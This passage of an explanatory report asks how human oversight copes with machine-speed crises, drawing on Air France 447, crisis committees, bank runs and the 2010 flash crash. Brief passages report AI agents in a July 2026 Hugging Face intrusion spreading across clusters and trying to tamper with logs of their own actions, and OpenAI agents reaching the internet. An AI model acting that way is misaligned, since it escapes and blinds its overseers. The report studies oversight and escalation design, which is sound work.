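| 2:11:37 | 1 min 32 s | The second copilot took control, and the first took it back almost at once |
| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returned; seconds later the stall warning stopped, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2:12:17 | 2 min 12 s | The flying copilot lowered the nose, and the stall warning soon returned |
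| 2:14:17 | 4 min 12 s | The ground proximity warning sounded |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the flying copilot mostly did the opposite, and the crew never identified the stall. The original fault was modest. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the aircraft had been flying level when the autopilot disconnected. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Its first steps, which pilots memorised, would have held a safe attitude and engine thrust while the crew looked up exact values. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the procedure.

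The warnings also gave misleading feedback. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became too unreliable for the computers to use, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. A pilot relying on the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was making things worse.

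Calling the captain did not help either. He came back 52 seconds after the first call, which is fast for any escalation procedure. But he had missed the first 97 seconds, including the climb that led to the stall, and the stall warning stopped just as he arrived. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but less than three minutes to work out what his colleagues had done. Senior officials who join a fast incident late face the same difficulty, because they know less about it than the less experienced people on duty.

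The trained pilots did not act on an alarm that sounded for 54 seconds. The BEA cites research showing that operators may ignore alarms that are aggressive, rare and unreliable, and that people under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear. It also compared the accident with 17 similar events on other flights. Those crews, too, had found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely used the airspeed procedure, and many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. Crews can therefore trust the autopilot too much before a failure and still distrust the alarm after it.

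In November 2008, before the accident, Air France told its A330 and A340 pilots about six such incidents, in which crews had felt no sign of an approaching stall although the warning had sounded. The notice did not repeat the airspeed procedure. Both copilots had practised that procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise simulated a take-off. According to AVweb, neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

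Responsibility for the crash is still disputed. In May 2026 a French appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, and AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Prosecutors had cited poor training and the companies' failure to follow up on earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal again. Whatever the final verdict, the training record supports the court's wider view of the causes. The copilots were the backup for a system that rarely failed, and they had not practised handling this failure at the altitude where it occurred.

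### Is a human approver only a formality?

Hill and Gerras, in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, argue that keeping a person in charge of each decision will not work in a fast war fought with AI. Both teach at the US Army War College, and their essay is an argument rather than a study. They expect decisions to arrive faster than people can examine them. People would then clear the backlog by approving decisions in bundles, accepting whatever the machine recommends or changing its settings without permission, which would leave the machine making decisions that are formally theirs.

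Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding "zero added value as a human". Another intelligence officer spoke of 36,000 more targets waiting. One person would need 200 hours to approve them all at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes each.

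During the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents took an action every 22 seconds on average. A single reviewer approving each one would have had to work day and night at about the pace of the Lavender user. For any action that took a minute to understand, Ghanem's ratio of available time to review time would have been well below one. Hill and Gerras are right about the approval of individual actions at this speed.

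Their argument is weaker where people can pause events. A laboratory can pause its own evaluation to give a reviewer as much time as necessary, although a commander under fire may be unable to pause the fighting. People also do better when they make fewer and larger decisions. In the cyber defence simulation described earlier, review by simulated humans was slower but contained more attacks than letting the language model act alone. This result supports human review only where the attack leaves time for it.

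Drills, checklists and displays can help people use those minutes well. The BEA says that for a crew to respond well to a sudden fault, the signs must be noticeable and credible, and must quickly point to the right procedure. The crew must also have rehearsed the first steps until they are automatic, and no other signal should suggest a different action. Most of this was missing on Air France 447, so the accident is weak evidence against drills in general, though it does show that a drill may not carry over to different conditions. FLYING's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA called for significant improvements in initial and recurrent training.

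A checklist helps only if people realise that it applies. Some of the crews in the 17 similar events did not use the "unreliable airspeed" procedure because they read the title as meant for cases of doubt, and they had no doubt that their speeds were wrong. An AI incident checklist could avoid this if its entry titles described what staff will see, such as an agent reaching the internet, rather than a diagnosis such as loss of control.

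Training can also pass on cues that experts use but cannot name. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about specific cases and identified the signs of infection they relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They then turned these signs into a teaching programme for new nurses. Laboratories could interview the staff who handled the July alerts in the same way, though a handful of incidents will yield far fewer reliable cues than years of nursing.

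Better displays can save time but cannot correct false data. In October 1996 the pilots of an Aeroperu Boeing 757 flew for about 30 minutes with false speed and altitude readings because maintenance staff had left tape over the pressure sensors. Overspeed and stall warnings sounded together. The pilots asked the air traffic controller for their altitude and trusted the answer, without realising that the controller's figure came from their own aircraft. They had far more time than the crew of Air France 447 but still hit the sea. The agents in July 2026 tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so people supervising AI need at least one source of information that the agents cannot alter.

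## Crisis committees and the weekend closures that give them time

No single official can commit several government departments, send in troops and promise public money to a failing bank, so these decisions go to a crisis committee. The British committee is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The National Security Council system does similar work in the United States.

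### How the two committees work

COBR follows *The Amber Book*, a Cabinet Office manual from April 2025. Local services handle most British emergencies, and a single lead department handles most of those that need central government. COBR takes over when the effects cross several sectors or when the lead department can no longer coordinate the response. The thresholds also include rare events that differ greatly from existing plans, which would favour convening COBR for a new kind of AI incident.

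Duty officers watch for emergencies around the clock. When they or a department raise an alarm, the Cabinet Office assesses the event and advises the Prime Minister's Office, which decides whether to activate COBR. If there is doubt, the Cabinet Office considers it generally better to activate the committee and stand it down later.

COBR has no fixed membership. The chair, usually the prime minister or another senior minister, chooses who attends. Officials normally meet first to work out which questions ministers need to decide. Everyone present should have the authority to commit their department, and a minister who cannot come may send a junior minister with the power to decide.

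Staff brief the committee with the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, a document they compile from departments' reports. In the indicative timetable for the second day of a crisis, officials meet three hours after staff start work. Departments send fresh reports at five hours and ministers meet at seven, so the ministers' information is about two hours old. COBR can work faster, but the AI agents spread across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than seven hours.

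A ministerial COBR is a cabinet committee, so its decisions bind the whole government. Ministers carry them out through their own departments, and can also use emergency regulations, military help, public alerts and emergency spending. But the government may have no power over the organisation where the trouble starts.

The US National Security Council advises the president, who decides. By law its members include the vice-president and the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the treasury. Below it, the Principals Committee brings together cabinet secretaries without the president, and the Deputies Committee brings together their seconds-in-command. Lower committees try to settle issues before passing them up. A president can skip all these layers in an emergency, whereas COBR exists to reach collective agreement. A 2016 presidential directive assigned roles for cyber incidents in advance.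 The Justice Department would lead in pursuing the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security would lead in helping victims, and the intelligence director's office would lead in providing intelligence support.

### From alarm to meeting

British health officials had not settled such roles when the WannaCry worm struck on Friday 12 May 2017. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, including many computers in England's National Health Service (NHS). The times of the health service's response come from Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Those of the COBR meeting come from The Guardian's live blog *Cyber-attack* (2017).

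| London time | Since first alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, late morning | | The first hospital trusts reported problems |
| 13:06 | 0 | NHS England's emergency team received its first notification |
| 16:00 | 2 h 54 min | With 16 trusts reporting attacks, NHS England declared a major incident and held a national conference call |
| 16:55 | 3 h 49 min | NHS Digital, the service's IT body, sent out technical advice |
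| 17:00 | 3 h 54 min | The health secretary joined a briefing |
| 18:45 | 5 h 39 min | Officials settled that NHS England would lead the response |
| Evening | | A security researcher stopped the worm from locking more machines |
| Saturday, 14:30 | 25 h 24 min | Scheduled start of the ministerial COBR meeting |
| By 15:36 | 26 h 30 min | The meeting had ended |

The blog first mentioned the meeting at 10:27 on Saturday, according to News Sniffer, a site that archives changes to news pages. By then the worm had stopped spreading because the researcher had registered a web address hidden in its code, without realising that this would stop it. Ministers therefore met too late to contain the attack and could only manage the recovery.

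The slow start on Friday added to the disruption. At least 80 of England's 236 trusts were disrupted, but the worm had infected only 34 of them. The National Audit Office found that some of the other 46 had shut down devices or cut themselves off from the network because they lacked timely central direction. Isolating a hospital may have been a sensible precaution for staff who did not know how the worm spread, but it also stopped external email, so some hospitals could not receive the advice when it came.

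On Friday 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, at 06:27 London time, but the crashed machines still needed repair. COBR met that morning with officials and no ministers, according to The Independent's *Whitehall crisis officials working on IT outage, Cabinet minister says*. The minister Ellie Reeves later told Parliament that officials met again the same day (Reeves, 2024, *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike*). Reuters' *UK’s Starmer being kept updated on IT outage* (2024) reports that the prime minister had not convened COBR, which is consistent with the other accounts if it means a COBR meeting of ministers.

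Officials thus met within hours, whereas ministers took about a day to meet during WannaCry. Leaving ministers out probably saved time, and it was reasonable because the officials' main task was to keep public services running during the repairs. In both cases, somebody outside government had stopped new damage.

### What deliberation buys

The clearest benefit during WannaCry was coordination. Hospital staff had been ringing NHS England, NHS Digital and the police, and nobody was sure who was in charge. Once officials organised the response, they asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had patched its computers or begun repairs. Previously, nobody had formally checked whether trusts followed advice to patch, and NHS Digital had no power to make them follow it. Officials also agreed to secure emergency care first and then family doctors' practices.

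Deliberation also makes decisions more legitimate. Somebody has to choose which hospitals get help first or whose losses the taxpayer will cover, and people who lose out have more reason to accept the choice from ministers who answer to Parliament. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that to set clear goals in a crisis, ministers and officials need to have the right conversations to test and refine their priorities. One person acting alone at speed has little chance to do this.

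Time allows people to correct early errors, though holding a meeting does not guarantee that they will. Responders first assumed that WannaCry had arrived in phishing emails, but within days security researchers worked out that it had probably entered through network ports exposed to the internet. NHS England also wrongly listed three organisations as infected.

Ministers were able to meet within a day, but they still lacked an accurate picture of the attack. After the meeting, the home secretary said that the attack had hit 48 trusts and that all but six were back to normal, according to BBC News' *NHS 'robust' after cyber-attack*. The Guardian reports that she also said all emergency departments were operating normally. But Smart found that five trusts were diverting some emergency patients that day, and the count of affected trusts later rose to 80.

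### When should an AI incident reach a committee?

Officials can convene faster if someone has already defined which events they need to hear about. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in order. Assessors first check that AI was a cause and that the incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use. They then escalate at once, without needing proof of harm, if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if the developer has lost control of the model.

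For other incidents, assessors group cases with a common cause, rate the harm on a five-level scale and ask whether the harm crosses borders or cannot be undone. The last criterion covers near misses. Assessors then put each incident in one of three classes: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries need information or support, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

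The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. A state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, but a case of strategic misbehaviour by an autonomous agent produced only an alert. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss something, but they do show a fault in existing law, which mostly applies only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer could see the theft immediately and never learn of the harm, because it would occur on other people's systems.

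The "loss of developer control" criterion would arguably have covered OpenAI's agents from when they reached the internet in May, but the team that noticed this would still have had to apply it and tell somebody.

Several of these regimes do set clocks, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
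|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

All four deadlines are for companies to report to a government, and none requires the government to meet or decide by a particular time. The shortest is 24 hours, while OpenAI now allows its staff one hour to pause a flagged activity. A report that arrives after a day can help officials warn other companies, but it is too late to start the response to a machine-speed incident.

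China has gone furthest in treating AI as a national emergency risk. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide incident handling into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines call for providers to act swiftly but set no deadline in hours. But since November 2025, China's general cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident.

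Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, says China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That may be generous, because Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures for preventing AI catastrophes underdeveloped. Grundy and Sadler want Australia to write its own plan rather than rely on its cyber arrangements, which apply when an event damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A model that coaches someone in making a biological weapon does none of these things, so officials might call in the wrong experts and argue about who leads. The July 2026 intrusion would have fitted the cyber definition well, at least at Hugging Face, so the gap does not affect every AI incident. More practically, they propose agreeing in advance who may restrict a model or isolate a system,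 and learning what else depends on it.

### The weekend as a pause

WannaCry did little damage to family doctors' services because it struck on a Friday, and most practices close at weekends. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had installed the necessary patches. Financial authorities deliberately use weekends to gain the kind of time that the health service got by luck.

The New York stock market closes at 16:00 on Friday, and the first large Asian markets open at about 20:00 on Sunday, New York time. For about 52 hours, investors cannot sell most shares and depositors cannot move most large sums. The closure delays the harm while the committee continues to work. US regulators usually close a failing bank on a Friday evening and try to reopen it on Monday under a new owner.

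The best-known such weekend, in September 2008, was an attempt to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 September, evening | Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gathered the heads of Wall Street's largest firms and told them not to expect public money |
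| Saturday | The bankers examined Lehman's assets and planned a joint fund to take on the worst of them; Bank of America turned to buying Merrill Lynch, leaving Barclays as Lehman's only bidder |
| Sunday, morning | The bankers had broadly agreed to contribute, but British regulators would not waive the shareholder vote that Barclays needed before it could guarantee Lehman's trades |
| Sunday, 14:00 | Derivatives dealers opened a special session to replace trades that a Lehman bankruptcy would break |
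| Sunday, 18:00 | The special session ended, two hours later than planned |
| Sunday, 20:00 | The Sydney stock market opened; Tokyo, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul were closed for public holidays |
| Monday, 01:45 | Lehman filed for bankruptcy |

Even with most of Asia on holiday, the committee missed its deadline by nearly six hours. The weekend still produced some useful decisions. Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, the next firm likely to fail, for about $50 billion. Ten banks set up a $70 billion fund that any of them could borrow from, and the Federal Reserve widened the range of assets it would lend against. But a shareholder vote would have taken at least a month, so it could not have been completed that weekend.

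Switzerland faced the same obstacle in March 2023, when customers and investors were leaving Credit Suisse. The government used emergency law to let UBS buy the bank without a shareholder vote at either company, and announced the deal on Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened. The regulator also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that this order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal. The authorities acted before markets opened partly by skipping procedures that normally make such decisions legitimate.

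### Silicon Valley Bank

Ten days before the Credit Suisse deal, a run in California had moved too fast for this method. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and held about $175 billion in deposits, most of them above the limit for federal insurance. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, after the stock market closed, it disclosed a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers, many of whom knew each other or shared investors, urged one another to withdraw their money.

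They withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, which would be more than $1 million per second if spread over ten hours. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday. Together, the two sums came to about four-fifths of all deposits. Customers of Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to have failed until then, withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days in 2008.

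Regulators could not wait until Friday evening and closed Silicon Valley Bank that morning. They then used the weekend to stop the panic from spreading. Protecting uninsured depositors required two-thirds votes by the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the approval of the treasury secretary, who had to consult the president first. At 18:15 on Sunday, New York time, 45 minutes before the Sydney stock market opened, the authorities announced that all depositors would get their money and that banks could borrow from a new Federal Reserve programme.

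A faster decision by the Federal Reserve might not have saved the bank either, because some of the delays were in transmitting and acting on decisions rather than making them. The bank had pledged few assets to the Fed as collateral, had not tested its borrowing arrangements and could not transfer more collateral quickly enough.

### Markets that never close

USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant always to be worth one dollar), kept trading through that weekend. Its issuer, Circle, revealed late on Friday that $3.3 billion of its reserves, about 8% of the total, were at Silicon Valley Bank. On Saturday the token fell below 90 cents. Holders could sell it at any hour, but banks were closed, which made it hard to exchange tokens for dollars at full value. The price recovered after the authorities guaranteed the deposits.

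If shares and large bank deposits moved around the clock, regulators would have to make their decisions during falls like this one. The shift to round-the-clock movement is incomplete. The Federal Reserve's FedNow system has carried instant payments at all hours since July 2023, but it caps the size of each payment. US stock exchanges' plans for near-continuous trading have mostly covered weekdays, which would shorten overnight closures but leave most of the weekend closure in place. Automatic trading and payments by software agents would make it more tempting to remove the remaining closures.

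Governments can still order a closure. Cyprus shut its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013 while it negotiated a rescue. Unlike a scheduled weekend, though, such a closure requires someone to make a decision during the run, and customers who expect it will hurry to withdraw their money before it begins.

### Central bank help that opens on a trigger

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue that AI will speed up financial crises. In a shock, each bank or fund must decide whether to run or stay. Staying is usually better if the others stay, but if they run, the last to leave loses most, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. People take time to gather information and persuade their colleagues, which gives a central bank time to reassure them. AI systems could analyse the same events and act almost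 at once. Selling that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours, and a shock that firms would previously have had time to absorb could become a crisis.

This is a forecast, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank does not show what AI would add, because it needed only worried people with phones and online banking. It does make part of the argument more plausible by showing how much faster a run can happen when communication and payment become easier. AI systems might also calm a crisis if they correctly judged that a bank was sound and kept money there. The danger is greatest when many firms' systems reach the same pessimistic conclusion at the same time.

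Central banks usually decide during a crisis whether to offer special loans or buy assets, and on what terms. Danielsson and Uthemann propose triggered facilities, which would open under rules set beforehand. A central bank might, for example, lend against government bonds as soon as their price had fallen by a stated amount within an hour. Like a circuit breaker, this is a pre-authorised automatic response, but it supplies money instead of disconnecting something. If firms trusted the promise, fewer would have a reason to run, and the facility might rarely have to lend. Deposit insurance works in a similar way for small savers.

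One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A fund that can count on support after a 10% fall may borrow more and hold less cash. Central banks have often kept their intentions vague for this reason, but investors can misread a vague policy. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped finance the sale of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, and many investors expected similar help for Lehman six months later. With a rule, they would at least have known whether to expect it. Central banks can limit moral hazard by charging a high interest rate and lending less than the collateral is worth, but a firm close to failure may then be unable to borrow enough.

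Firms may also game the trigger. If the central bank starts buying a bond after a 10% fall, a fund with a large holding might sell some of it at a 9% loss to push the fall to 10%, then sell the rest to the central bank. AI systems would probably be good at finding such strategies. A secret threshold would be harder to exploit but would not reassure anyone.

Banks exploited the emergency lending programme of March 2023 even though it had no automatic trigger. A published formula set the interest rate on its loans, and by late 2023 that rate had dropped below the rate the Federal Reserve paid on banks' deposits. Banks could therefore profit by borrowing from the Federal Reserve and depositing the money there. Lending under the programme rose from about $110 billion in early November to nearly $170 billion in late January, when the Federal Reserve raised the loan rate. Officials took weeks to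 close the loophole, although it was visible in public data.

An automatic facility would need a quicker correction. It could open for two days, with a cap on total lending, and then close unless officials renewed it. That would limit the losses from a false trigger or a manipulated price, and give the committee about as long as a weekend to decide what to do next.

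## Trading halts and the 2010 flash crash

A trading halt is a temporary stop to trading in one security or a whole market. An exchange's computers can impose one without waiting for a committee to decide. One of the best-known halts lasted only five seconds, during the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares. One contract was then worth about $55,000. The E-mini trades only on an electronic platform run by the Chicago exchange operator CME. Its price usually moves before the prices of the shares in the index.

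### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share markets. Most of the times below come from a joint account their staffs released on 30 September 2010, which forms part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The times for individual shares come from Lee, Cheng and Koh's *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*.

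| New York time | Since the sale began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:00 | 0 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 14:42 | 10 min | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, began to sell |
| 14:45:28 | 13 min 28 s | The E-mini reached its low, down 5.1%; CME's system paused trading |
| 14:45:33 | 13 min 33 s | Trading resumed and the price steadied |
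| 14:46 | 14 min | Longer-term buyers began to push the E-mini up |
| 14:47:15 | 15 min 15 s | Procter & Gamble, at about $60 before the crash, traded at $39.37 |
| 14:47:54 | 15 min 54 s | Accenture, at about $40 before the crash, traded at one cent |
| 15:08 | 36 min | The E-mini was nearly back at its starting price |

Traders were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis, and there were fewer buyers than usual. To protect shares it owned, the fund company set its program to target sales of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly that used up the order.

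On 6 May, high volume mostly meant that fast traders were passing the same contracts around, although it normally means that a market can absorb a large sale. These high-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell many times a second and avoid holding much for long. According to slides by Kirilenko and colleagues, economists who studied the crash for the CFTC, 16 such accounts bought 153,804 contracts during the fall and sold 152,436, a net purchase of only 1,368. All their trades still counted towards the volume that set the program's pace.

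A simple model shows when such a loop feeds itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading over the following minute, on top of a steady background volume B:

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

Here V(t) is the volume in minute t. If k is above 1/0.09, or about 11, volume grows every minute without any new reason to trade. This would happen if each contract changed hands a dozen times between fast traders. The model leaves out price, as the program did.

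Most of the E-minis the program sold went to traders who bought them cheaply and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the fall to the stock market. Buyers demanded lower and lower prices and then largely disappeared. By 14:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, while the program still had about 40,000 to sell.

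### Why five seconds could be enough

Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's Stop Logic checked whether a chain of these orders would move the E-mini outside a preset range of six index points, or about 0.6%. If so, it paused trading before the orders could execute.

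For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME then reopened the market with an auction, as it did every morning. An auction collects orders and matches them at a single price, so a trader gains nothing by being a millisecond faster than the others. Without the pause, anyone who placed a buy order risked being the only buyer when the next wave of selling arrived.

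The five-second halt was too short for a person to reassess the US economy, but many of the missing buyers were computers, and a trading computer can react in a millisecond. Once the price had stopped falling, people and institutions were able to buy in volume.

The pause worked even though the large seller stayed in the market. The seller's program calculated its target from a full minute of trading volume, so five seconds without trading would barely have slowed it, and it sold more than half of its contracts afterward, as the price rose.

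It is still uncertain how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. It began at the bottom of the fall, but a safeguard triggered during an extreme fall will often start near the bottom, and buyers might have returned anyway. In their slides, Kirilenko and colleagues left open how the pause had worked. The 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) recommends more such pauses, arguing that a short stop and a coordinated reopening make traders supply buying interest together instead of racing each other. That explanation fits the events well, but a single pause cannot prove it.

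### Why some shares went on falling

Individual shares had no equivalent pause. The same share traded on many exchanges and private trading systems, each with its own safeguards. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could switch a share into a slower mode when its price moved sharply, to give buyers time to arrive. The other venues kept trading, and computers sent orders to them instead.

The NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 14:45:52, but the share price kept falling elsewhere for another 83 seconds. Accenture's kept falling for 104 seconds. Lee and colleagues argue that these uneven halts may have made the crash worse by driving buyers away when they were most needed. The timing for those two shares supports this, but a third, 3M, reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, so something else must have caused its fall.

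Prices fell so far partly because many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. When prices moved too much, their systems stopped quoting until staff could check that the data were right and the firm's risk was acceptable. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once. Orders to sell at any price, including stop orders from small investors, were then matched with stub quotes, which were offers to buy at a cent or so that dealers posted only because they were required to quote some price.

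Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 14:40 prices. About 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like single ones. Between 14:45 and 14:50, more than 70% of the trades that exchanges later cancelled were short sales (sales of borrowed shares) against stub quotes. Lee and colleagues infer that computers placed at least some of these short sales, because an experienced trader has almost nothing to gain by short-selling a share for a cent.

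### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staffs traced the crash to the sell program, whose effect was magnified by other computers' trading in an already nervous market. The next day, CME Group (2010) disagreed, defending the sale as small and as ordinary protection against a fall. It said the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the last three and a half minutes of the fall, when prices dropped most steeply. It also said the company sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

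These figures are compatible with the regulators' own. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards. But a share of total volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when most of the volume is fast traders swapping contracts. In the later version of their paper, which the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, Kirilenko and colleagues measured net selling instead. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building positions bought. The program's 35,000 were enough to account for the whole gap. By comparison, the high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. CME also had an interest in the answer, since the trouble had started on its platform.

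Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash. Their 2014 revision also said that these traders made it worse by taking the last available buy orders and selling what they held when buyers were scarcest. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts. The journal version says only that this selling "coincided" with further falls. Its main finding is that the traders behaved during the fall much as they had on the previous three days.

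Both versions can be right. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the volume sold immediately at the best available price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before that price dropped. Selling this way only brings forward a tiny price change when buyers are plentiful, but it does more harm when hardly any are left. "Amplified" is therefore a reasonable reading, although the journal paper did not test what would have happened without these traders. The paper is also not independent support for the official account, which drew partly on the paper's first version.

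The authorities later identified Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, as another contributor to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Sarao had used a spoofing program on the day of the crash but, according to the authorities, switched it off at about 14:40. The program may have helped to weaken the market, but it was not running during the steepest fall.

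### The layers of protection since 2010

CME asked regulators to adopt uniform price limits, require short pauses in all markets, end stub quotes and set rules in advance for cancelling trades. US authorities and exchanges had introduced versions of all four by 2013. The main automatic limits during the trading day are now as follows.

| Protection | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies' shares above $3 | 5% from the recent average price | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge |
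| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Price band, shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | Down 13% | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Down 20% | Closed for the rest of the day |

From 15:35 until the close at 16:00, the price bands double in width for large companies' shares and for shares at or below $3. The first two levels of market-wide halt can be triggered only before 15:25, and each at most once a day.

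In 2010, the thresholds for a market-wide halt were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell about 9%, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon. Today's rule, which halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, would have stopped it. The index had closed at 1,165.87 the day before, so the threshold would have been 1,084.26, and the index fell to 1,065.79. A halt would probably have prevented the trades at one cent, but it would also have closed the market just as the E-mini was about to recover.

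CME's Velocity Logic still pauses a futures contract for a few seconds when the price moves too far within a short period. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains that the system also pauses the related options, which keeps them from trading against a futures price that has stopped moving. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the futures resume, so traders can reset their prices. S&P 500 futures also have daytime price limits at 7%, 13% and 20%, in line with the halts for shares.

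Other controls act before an order reaches the exchange. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to automatically block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look mistaken in price or size. Each broker sets its own thresholds. These checks can fail, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. They cancelled trades from 6 May 2010 that were at least 60% away from the 14:40 price, a cut-off they chose only after the crash. Lee and colleagues warn that such cancellations discourage people from buying during the next crash, because a buyer who has already resold the shares may be left with a loss. Trades within the daytime price bands now generally stand. Before the market opens and after it closes, exchanges can cancel a trade if it is at least 20% away from the reference price for shares up to $25, 10% for those up to $50,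 and 6% for those above $50.

### A price band, worked through

In June 2010 exchanges began pausing trading in shares that moved 10% within five minutes. The pause came only after a bad trade had happened, and a single typing error could trigger it. According to the SEC, exchanges proposed replacing this rule in April 2011 with price bands, in a system called limit up-limit down. The new system prevents bad trades from happening.

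Procter & Gamble, at about $60 before the crash, belongs to the 5% group. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. If that is $60, then

lower band = $60 × (1 − 0.05) = $57

upper band = $60 × (1 + 0.05) = $63

No exchange may execute a trade below $57, so the trade at $39.37, 34% below the reference price, could not happen. If sellers drive the lowest offer down to $57 and nobody buys, the share enters a limit state for 15 seconds. If buyers take all the offers at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share, in this case the NYSE, pauses trading on every venue for five minutes, then reopens the share with an auction. It can extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still too far apart.

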